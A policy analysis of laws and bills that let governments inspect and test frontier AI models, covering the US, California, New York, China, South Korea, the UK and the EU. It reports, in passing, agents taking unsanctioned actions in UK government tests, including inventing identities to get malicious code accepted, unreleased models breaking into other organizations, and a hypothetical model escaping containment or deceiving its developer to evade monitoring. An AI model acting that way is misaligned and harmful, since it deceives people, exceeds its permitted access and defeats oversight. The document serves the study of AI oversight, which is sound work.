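Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of the main bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department and require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part. If the department asked, a developer would have to provide the model's code, training data and weights, along with details of its architecture and training. A developer that did not comply could not release the model. The EU's rules mention only "access" to weights, but this bill would require developers to provide them, so the department could probably insist on a copy.

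Three newer proposals would give the job to a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ in who would do the testing.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
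| Main sponsors | Hawley, Blumenthal | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy |
| Department | Energy | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce |
| Who tests | A government program | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Condition for release | Taking part in the program | None in advance, but officials can block a dangerous model | Official approval | Meeting federal safety standards |
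| Stronger state laws | Not addressed | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Stage in December 2026 | Introduced | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. That draft would require every large developer to hire at least one "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). Trahan's revised bill still relies on such organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Officials would learn about a model mostly from the organization's findings, so what they learned would depend on how much access the organization had and how well it used that access.

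Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent evaluators, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so delays would hurt the developer. In the EU, a provider that refuses access can keep selling its model until the Commission restricts it, whereas under MONITOR a developer that refused evaluators access might not be allowed to release its model at all. Hashim and colleagues argue that the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 supports that comparison.

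The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would station government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before "internal or external deployment," so a company would have to submit a model before its own engineers started using it. EU lawyers still dispute whether EU law covers such internal use. The Commerce secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

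The SAFE draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such a limit, officials would need to know about training runs in progress as well as finished models, which is a good reason to have evaluators on site.

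Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner put forward another bill in September 2026, which would create an AI Safety Board and impose daily penalties.

### Which developers would be covered, and what refusal would cost

The July version of FRONTIER used the same threshold as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 10^26 operations, but also counted any substantial modification after the original training run, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore cross the threshold if its developer used another 2 × 10^25 to substantially modify it.

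That version placed heavier duties on "large" and "very large" developers, defined by how much they and their affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. California's law uses revenue instead. Unlike a spending test, a revenue test would exclude a laboratory that raises billions from investors but sells nothing, even though it could have the most capable model in the country.

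The July bill set penalties of up to $10 million a day. A company that refused to comply for 60 days could owe $600 million, roughly the most that the EU could fine a company with annual revenue of $20 billion for refusing access. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill instead set a minimum of $1 million a day, or at least $365 million over a year. That is a large sum for a startup, but the biggest developers might tolerate it if they could keep a valuable model on the market. The bill's ban on releasing the model would probably worry them more.

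The SAFE sponsors promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### The retreat from overriding state laws

In the summer of 2026, passing a federal law on advanced AI seemed to require overriding many state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced models, but thought the draft would override so much state law that it was harmful overall. The narrower July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the largest models, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER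 Act Is Congress's Best*.

Even the narrower version would have stopped states from going further than Congress on audits, incident reports and disclosures, the subjects on which a state might want more access. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to set a minimum standard and let states add to it. Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling," and as of December, none of the three Commerce Department proposals would override stronger state laws.

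The Senate's leaders may still want a different bargain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on a draft bill that would let the federal government block models and would override state AI laws. This was probably the bill that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was reportedly negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, judged in October that the two senators were far from a deal.

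### Prospects in Congress

None of these bills had become law by December 5, 2026. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE sponsors released their text only on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, and had not yet introduced it as a bill.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help Schiff and Trahan get hearings and votes. Republican support will still matter because the president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says the two are still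 talking.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists the framework's required topics, which include internal governance, incident response and the security of unreleased model weights. When a company releases a new model, it must also publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments.

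Some information goes only to the state. About every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Few other legal duties anywhere clearly cover unreleased models. But the company decides how to assess the risk, and officials receive a summary of the results.

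Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Before passing the bill, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited several kinds of incident to those that cause harm, according to a legislative committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Because of that limit, the break-in at Hugging Face did not have to be reported. The definition does include one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

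SB 53 does not let officials test a model, see its code or enter a developer's offices. The attorney general enforces the law and can use older, general powers to subpoena records in an investigation, but those subpoenas cover only documents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the main duties.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework called for. OpenAI denied the accusation. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. A company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less in its framework, as long as the framework still covers the required subjects.

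California is still deciding how to apply the law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI regulation elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Some California lawmakers want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An audit requirement would give someone outside the company, though not necessarily a state official, a right to examine the model.

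### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it to resemble SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

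As amended, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, much as California's law does. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will collect the reports, and developers must also tell it who owns them. The department has long examined banks and insurers, but the act does not give the new office a comparable right to examine models.

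Illinois has also passed a law on the largest models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June federal draft defined a critical safety incident more broadly than California and New York by not requiring actual harm, but more narrowly by leaving out models that deceive their developers. A company subject to both sets of rules might report a model that escaped without causing harm only to the federal government, and a deceptive model only to the states.

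### One unreleased model under SAFE and SB 53

Suppose Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on March 1, 2027. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, on September 1, 2028. A California company with $5 billion in revenue trains a model from October 2028 to early January 2029, using 3 × 10^26 operations. It wants its engineers to start using the model on February 1 and plans to release it on June 1.

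Under SAFE, government evaluators would already be on site when training began. If CAISI had required the company to set a limit on how fast its models could improve, the evaluators could check its progress against that limit. In January, they would test the finished model before any engineer used it for ordinary work. If the final text or CAISI's rules gave them the right, they could fine-tune the model or read its activations without a copy leaving the premises. If the model did not meet the federal standards, the company could not put it into use. The evaluators could test it again before June, when it would have its commercial safeguards, and the Commerce secretary could still block the release.

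Under SB 53, officials could read the company's framework throughout, but it might not mention this model. They would probably first learn about the model itself from the next quarterly summary on internal use, which could arrive as late as the end of April, three months after the engineers began using the model. The company would publish its report on the model at release on June 1. From then on, officials could test the public version through its API, like any customer.

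Suppose the model breaks out of a test environment and copies files from another company, but nobody is hurt. SB 53 would probably not require a report unless the model had deceived its developer in a way the law covers. On-site evaluators under SAFE would have a good chance of hearing about the escape within days, though a company determined to hide it might still succeed.

If the company had instead finished the model in early 2028, the evaluators under SAFE would not yet have started work. The Commerce secretary would have only the emergency power to halt a model, which the bill would grant almost immediately. The secretary could use that power only after learning of the danger, most likely from the company, a whistleblower or an incident. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay before the evaluators start the draft's biggest problem. The government could shorten it by asking developers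 for early access, as it does now, and using the emergency power as a reason for them to agree.

### Delay and trade secrets

Developers have reason to fear that compulsory tests would delay their products. GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in a limited launch before officials cleared it for broad release, and an agency that had to approve every advanced model could easily take longer. Testing before internal use could hurt a company even more, because its engineers rely on their newest models to build the next ones. Maloy answers that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that her bill would give them clear rules. That is a fair reply about releases, but it does not address delays to internal use. A better argument for testing before internal use is that several of the models that broke into other organizations in 2026 were unreleased,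 so tests before release would have come too late.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, because there are only about five leading developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry. If so, SAFE might cause shorter delays than FRONTIER or MONITOR. But the government would have to recruit people whom AI companies would pay far more, and it would need a team in each company at the same time.

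Evaluators on those teams who spend months at a developer would also hear about unreleased products and new training methods, and might later take a job with a competitor. When the SAFE sponsors announced their outline, they promised "due process" for companies but did not mention trade secrets. But working on site avoids the greatest danger of the Hawley–Blumenthal approach, which is that government computers would hold a copy of the weights. The Energy Department has guarded nuclear weapons secrets for decades, so it is better placed than most agencies to protect such a copy from foreign intelligence services. SB 53 avoids most of these risks because the state collects so little information under it. It also lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and exempts their incident reports from the state's public records law.

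### Who controls the evaluators

A developer that hires its own evaluator can choose a lenient one or switch to another after a harsh report, much as banks once shopped for favorable credit ratings. The June draft addressed this through CAISI licenses, which evaluators could lose for careless work. That would deter obvious failures more than it would deter a habit of giving clients the benefit of the doubt.

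Evaluators whom everyone trusts are also hard to find. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the field is small and that critics have attacked some of its organizations for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. A licensing body could exclude those organizations for political reasons, and few others would have the skills to replace them.

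Government evaluators would not depend on the company for fees, but officials who work inside a company can come to adopt its point of view. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI developers, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Bank supervision has a mixed record. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to prevent this by normally limiting inspectors to seven years at one plant. AI evaluators would probably need to move much sooner because AI companies change so fast.

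The White House could also influence them. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had been told to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Under SAFE, an administration could have its own staff inside the offices of a developer it was in a dispute with, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic, and could block that developer's next model. Published standards and a right to go to court would limit abuse of that power, though a company waiting to release a product might settle anyway, as Anthropic did in June.

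Companies can also try to influence bills. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Jacobs defends SAFE by arguing that "no industry gets to police itself." Her bill would move the power to set standards from companies to the government, but officials would still need technical advice, and much of the expertise is in the companies they would regulate.

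## Inspection powers in China, South Korea, the UK and other EU laws

In China, a company cannot lawfully release most chatbots to the public until officials have reviewed them, and the review includes questioning the model. South Korea, the UK and the EU also have laws that let officials inspect AI products. South Korea wrote its law for AI, while the UK and EU laws mainly concern online platforms and personal data.

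| Power | What officials can demand | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Known use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2023 measures | Explanations of data and algorithms, technical support, tests before launch | A service open to the public | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | 796 services filed by February 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Documents and entry to business premises | A suspected breach or a complaint | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Investigations mostly deferred |
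| UK, Online Safety Act | Information, tests, remote viewing | Ofcom needs it to supervise online safety | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Investigation of Grok on X |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Data, access to algorithms, inspections | Supervision of a very large platform or search engine | 1% of turnover for refusing access, 6% for breaking the main duties | X's recommender system and Grok |
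| EU, data-protection law | Information, audits, access to premises and equipment | Use of personal data | €20 million or 4% of turnover | Several chatbots, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok |

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. Purely internal models may also fall outside the rules in the EU.

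Article 19 allows inspections of providers, who must cooperate and explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their labeling rules and their algorithm, according to the translation in CYRILLA, a database of laws on digital rights. They must also give inspectors "necessary technical, data, and other support and assistance." Inspectors do not need an incident or a suspicion to begin. The article does not mention weights or source code, and the technical support it requires could range from a test account to an engineer who runs queries for the inspectors.

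The penalties for breaking the measures come mainly from other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised many of that law's fines. If those statutes set no penalty, officials can warn the provider, order it to correct the problem, and suspend the service if it refuses.

Little is public about individual inspections under Article 19, but much more is known about the filing process that Article 17 requires before launch. According to the Library of Congress (2023), an April 2023 draft required every provider to apply for a security assessment before opening a generative AI service to the public, while the final measures require this only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities." Most public chatbots can influence opinion, so the exemption is narrow in practice.

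The provider first tests its own model. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions and sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. It must refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse everything. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

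The company sends its results and supporting documents to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials then test the model themselves. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that they were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies with batches of questions, many of them about politics and President Xi Jinping. They also reviewed training data. An employee of one company said that officials had carried out the audit in a conference room at its office. Another employee said that their company failed the first time without a clear explanation, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, and that the process took months. Both employees were anonymous, but their accounts fit the published requirements.

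MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that companies completed 446 filings in 2025, bringing the total to 748. The total had reached 796 by February 28, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Another 481 applications had gone through a simpler local registration for products that use an already filed model through an API. A live product must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number.

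The total overstates how many different models officials have examined. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* counts 92 registered models in the city that companies developed independently and 109 that they fine-tuned from models already on the register. Even so, no other government is known to have tested so many AI products as a condition of release.

In 2025 and 2026 the CAC extended its checks to new kinds of product. AI companions that imitate people must now undergo a security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). App stores must verify that a service complies before listing it, so a company that skips the filing risks losing its distribution. The CAC may also take the service down, particularly if it has many users or produces illegal content.

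The published tests mostly measure whether a chatbot says something forbidden. A model could pass them and still be very good at finding software flaws, because its answers to political questions reveal little about that ability. The 90% pass mark would also be far too low for the most dangerous subjects. It allows 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, but a model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon in just one of 1,000 answers would be a serious danger.

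### South Korea's deferred investigations

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 40 lets the Ministry of Science and ICT investigate a company if it suspects the company of breaching certain duties or receives a complaint about it. These duties include labeling AI-generated content, managing the risks of models trained with large amounts of compute, and protecting people from "high-impact" systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring. The ministry can demand documents and send officials into the company's offices to examine its books, papers and other materials or objects. If the ministry finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct the breach.

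The Act does not expressly let those officials run a model. They could argue that a model on a company's servers is one of the "objects" they may examine, much as US officials might have argued that a model was "property" under the Defense Production Act. A company could answer that examining an object does not include sending it thousands of prompts. The ministry would have a better case if the suspected breach concerned the model's behavior, such as a failure to label its images, because a few prompts would show whether the model was complying.

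The Act's duty to manage risk applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order and California's law. The ministry's implementing decree adds further conditions, and around the time the Act took effect, the ministry said that no existing model met them all. Covered developers must give the ministry the results of their risk management, so officials would start with documents.

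Refusing an inspection or violating a corrective order can lead to a fine of up to 30 million won, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Foreign companies with annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won may have to appoint a representative in South Korea, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine is 0.003% of annual revenue. Officials can serve a demand on the representative, but the fine gives a large developer almost no reason to obey it, and a corrective order or the publicity would matter more.

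Companies still objected to the power before it took effect. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported fears that a complaint about AI-generated content could trigger an investigation, and that a single investigation could cripple a startup. In response, the ministry planned to let officials skip an investigation if they already have enough evidence or if the complaint is unjust, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

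The ministry then postponed most enforcement. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, it announced a grace period of at least one year for fines, investigations and corrective orders. During that time it expects to investigate only in exceptional circumstances. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critical analysis from a privacy professionals' association, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium." The first year ends in January 2027, but the ministry could extend the grace period. No inspection of an AI developer under Article 40 appears to have become public.

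### The AI bill that Britain has not passed

AISI tests more leading models than almost any other government body, but it has no statutory power to demand access to them. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After Labour won the election that July, the King's Speech repeated the plan in vaguer terms. The government then postponed the bill several times. By December 2025, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had all but confirmed that there would be no bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). Ministers hoped to deal with some of the harms through the Online Safety Act and a criminal justice bill instead.

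The agent incidents of 2026, some of which happened in AISI's own tests, revived the idea. From July 25 to 28, AISI ran 122 cyber tests and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm. The incidents support testing models early, but they also show that officials can create a danger by testing them. A law that compels access would therefore need rules for how officials contain models, as well as for how developers provide access.

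On October 12 the UK government said it would consider stronger protections against AI risks through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions reports of serious incidents and near misses, but no right to test models. A week later, ministers proposed an amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent them from happening again.

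Smith (2026) reads the amendment much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article critical of it. In her account, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. Whether a developer came under the bill would depend on its model's customers. If an energy company relied on the model, for example, the developer could count as a critical supplier.

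That trigger would apply to a small model that runs a power station but not to a dangerous one that no essential service uses. A developer could avoid the law by refusing to sell to British utilities, though one that publishes its weights cannot control who uses them. Smith also warns of the harm to Britain, which depends on foreign models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. This shows that companies are willing to launch elsewhere first, though compulsory model testing cannot explain the British figure, because Britain had none.

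The government plans to follow the amendment with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. Until it writes those rules, the amendment is unlikely to give officials a power they can use. In November, a committee of MPs still listed "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in British law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI sees a model before release. It also notes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the US and China, beyond the reach of British law. Enforcing a statute would therefore depend on what those companies have to lose in Britain, mainly their customers and offices.

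The government has so far responded with diplomacy. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that countries must unite behind the principle that humans retain control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek common standards through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 before introducing a dedicated AI law. AISI will therefore probably depend on developers' consent for at least another year.

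### Ofcom's power to order tests

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has a power to demand information that AISI lacks. Section 100 of the Online Safety Act, *Power to require information*, lets it demand any information it needs for its work on online safety, including information a company must first "obtain or generate". Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* explains that this includes making a company perform a test. Ofcom can also require the company to let an authorized person watch remotely, in real time, as its systems operate or as it runs the test.

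Ofcom could test whether a social network's image generator would undress people in photographs by ordering the company to submit 1,000 specified requests, record every result and let an official watch. Watching live would make it harder for the company to replace embarrassing results afterwards. But the company would still operate the system, so officials would have to trust that it was testing the same version that the public uses. To check this, Ofcom could use its other powers, which Bristows' *Ofcom finalises guidance on its OSA information gathering powers* lists as appointing a "skilled person" to help find breaches, interviewing staff, and entering, inspecting and auditing premises.

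Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can begin enforcement if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a company has failed to comply with an information notice or to assist a skilled person. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, compared with 3% for refusing access under the EU AI Act. Ignoring a notice can also be a crime, and Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who is personally liable for its answers.

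These penalties have less effect on a company with no presence in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer information requests. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay, and it had already sued Ofcom in a US court. A large AI developer with paying British customers and a London office would find it much harder to refuse.

Ofcom opened an investigation of X on January 12, 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, to make sexualized images of real people. It could use section 100 to make X test Grok, but has not announced such an order. In February it said it could not investigate how the separate Grok app creates such images, because the Act does not cover every chatbot. The Act mainly regulates search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with one another. Ofcom may therefore be able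 to require a test of a model on a social network but not of the same model in a separate app. Later that month the government promised to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content.

Even then, Ofcom would have to connect each test to online safety. It could order a test of whether a chatbot encourages suicide, but would have trouble justifying a test of whether an unreleased model can break out of a secure environment.

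### The Digital Services Act and X

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the Commission similar powers over online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can request information, inspect premises, and order a company to explain its algorithms and give access to them. It can send independent experts to help. Fines can reach 1% of worldwide turnover for ignoring an order for access to databases and algorithms, and 6% for breaking the Act's main duties.

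The Commission used several of these powers against X on January 17, 2025. It was already investigating the platform's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued additional investigatory measures regarding X's recommender system* lists three steps:

- a request for internal documents on the system and recent changes to it, due by February 15;
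- an order to keep documents about changes to the algorithms until the end of 2025; and
- a request for access to X's technical interfaces, including its commercial API.

The interfaces were for "direct fact-finding" on content moderation and how accounts go viral. Officials could collect posts, see how far each one spread and compare the results with X's explanations. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*, the retention order required X to keep the records until the end of 2025 or until the investigation finished.

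This was access to a working system under legal powers, but it was shallow. The commercial API, which X sells to outside developers, shows what happened to posts on the platform but does not let officials change the recommender system's inputs or read its internal values. *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms* (Armangau, 2025) reported the demands on the day the Commission made them. The Commission has not published what its staff found through the API. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for other breaches, which concerned X's blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, so the fine does not show whether X obeyed the January demands.

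A year later, on January 8, 2026, the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On January 26 it opened a new investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also extended the older case to cover X's move to a recommender system based on Grok.

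That extension matters because the DSA lets the Commission demand access to a platform's algorithms. If a language model chooses the posts, it is part of the algorithm, and an access order could cover it. Officials would not need to send a request under Article 91 of the AI Act or consult the AI Board first. But they would have to tie any tests to the platform's risks, such as the spread of illegal content, so they could not use the DSA to test whether Grok can help someone make a pathogen. Neither the retention order nor the opening of the investigation gave officials access to the model.

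French prosecutors used criminal law to search X's Paris offices on February 3, 2026, in an investigation that included Grok. A search can produce emails and documents, but a model that runs in American data centers is unlikely to be on a computer in Paris.

### Data-protection authorities and chatbots

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to AI models because developers train them on text about real people and store what users type. Article 58 lets a national authority demand information from a company, audit it, and enter its premises, with access to "any data processing equipment and means." That phrase seems wide enough to include servers that run a model. The authority can fine a company that refuses access up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also ban the processing, which may force the company to withdraw its product from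 the country.

Italy's authority has used the ban against several chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered the developer of Replika, an AI companion, to stop processing Italians' data. It gave OpenAI a similar order in March, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service after adding information for users and a way for them to object to their data being used for training. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company appealed.

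On January 28, 2025, the Italian authority gave the Chinese company DeepSeek 20 days to explain which personal data it collected, where it stored them and how it had trained its model. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the reply completely insufficient and ordered a block on January 30. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission must go through several steps before it can remove a model from the market. But the authority got no answers about the model from the Italian block, and anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's published weights.

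South Korea's privacy regulator got more information from DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025 while the regulator examined the service. The regulator found that the app had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance. Its technical analysis looked at where the data went, and officials could do much of that work with the public app.

The most recent cases concern Grok. Ireland's authority, which supervises X for the whole EU, opened an inquiry in April 2025 into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and another in February 2026 into sexualized images. The British privacy regulator opened investigations of X and xAI the same month.

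All these authorities can act only where personal data is involved, but that can still include testing a model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, published an opinion on when a model counts as anonymous. It told authorities to consider whether someone could extract training data from the model through queries or other attacks. Companies are supposed to document how well their models resist such attacks, and an authority that doubted the documents could use Article 58 of the GDPR to check them. The known chatbot cases have centred on companies' answers, their notices to users and the flow of data, and no authority has announced that it compelled a developer to open its model for such a test.

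### The closest working precedent

China's filing process is the closest existing example of officials testing AI models under legal compulsion. The officials choose questions, put them to the model and can prevent its launch. They have tested far more models than any voluntary program has. The process shows that a government can test large numbers of models before release if the tests are simple. Its speed depends on standard question banks and on local offices that share the work, but neither would help much with a new test of whether an agent can escape from its environment.

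China's testing system is a poor guide to what would happen in a country where developers can challenge the government in court. A Chinese company that fails may get no clear reason and has every incentive to adjust the model and try again. Developers can learn to pass a test this way without making their models safer. The EU rule that lets officials switch off a provider's logs is meant to address the same danger. Because the CAC does not publish its findings, outsiders cannot judge how often this happens in China.

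Among uses of powers that are subject to independent courts, the Commission's 2025 demand for access to X's interfaces comes closest to a precedent. Officials named the system they wanted to examine and asked for direct access so that they would not have to rely on the company's account. But a recommender system's effects are visible in millions of public posts, while many of a language model's dangerous abilities appear only if someone asks the right question. The British power to order a test and watch it live is therefore better suited to language models, and Ofcom has a chance to use it on a leading chatbot because Grok is part of X.

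## Legal limits on compelled access

A developer ordered to give a government access to its model can challenge the order in court. In the United States it would rely mainly on the Constitution, and in the EU on the Charter of Fundamental Rights and general principles of EU law. It could also ask its home government to invoke a trade agreement. No court is known to have ruled on an order to submit a language model for safety testing, so lawyers must predict the outcome from cases about salt producers, hotels, pesticides and X-ray scanners.

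### Searches and inspections in the United States

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes, but courts are lenient when an agency demands information in writing. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier decree. The Supreme Court upheld the order and accepted that an agency may investigate simply to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. Such a demand is valid if the agency has the authority to make it, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

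An order to open one named model for tests of its hacking ability would be specific and relevant enough, but a demand for every set of weights a company has ever trained might not be. The agency would have more trouble showing that it has the authority, because no federal statute clearly lets it require access for testing, though Congress could pass one.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police read hotel guest registers on demand and arrest hotelkeepers who refused. The Court ruled that hotels must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they face a penalty. An AI law could meet this condition by letting a developer ask a judge to narrow an access order before fines start. A law that imposed daily penalties from the first refusal, with no way to pause them, would be much easier to challenge in court.

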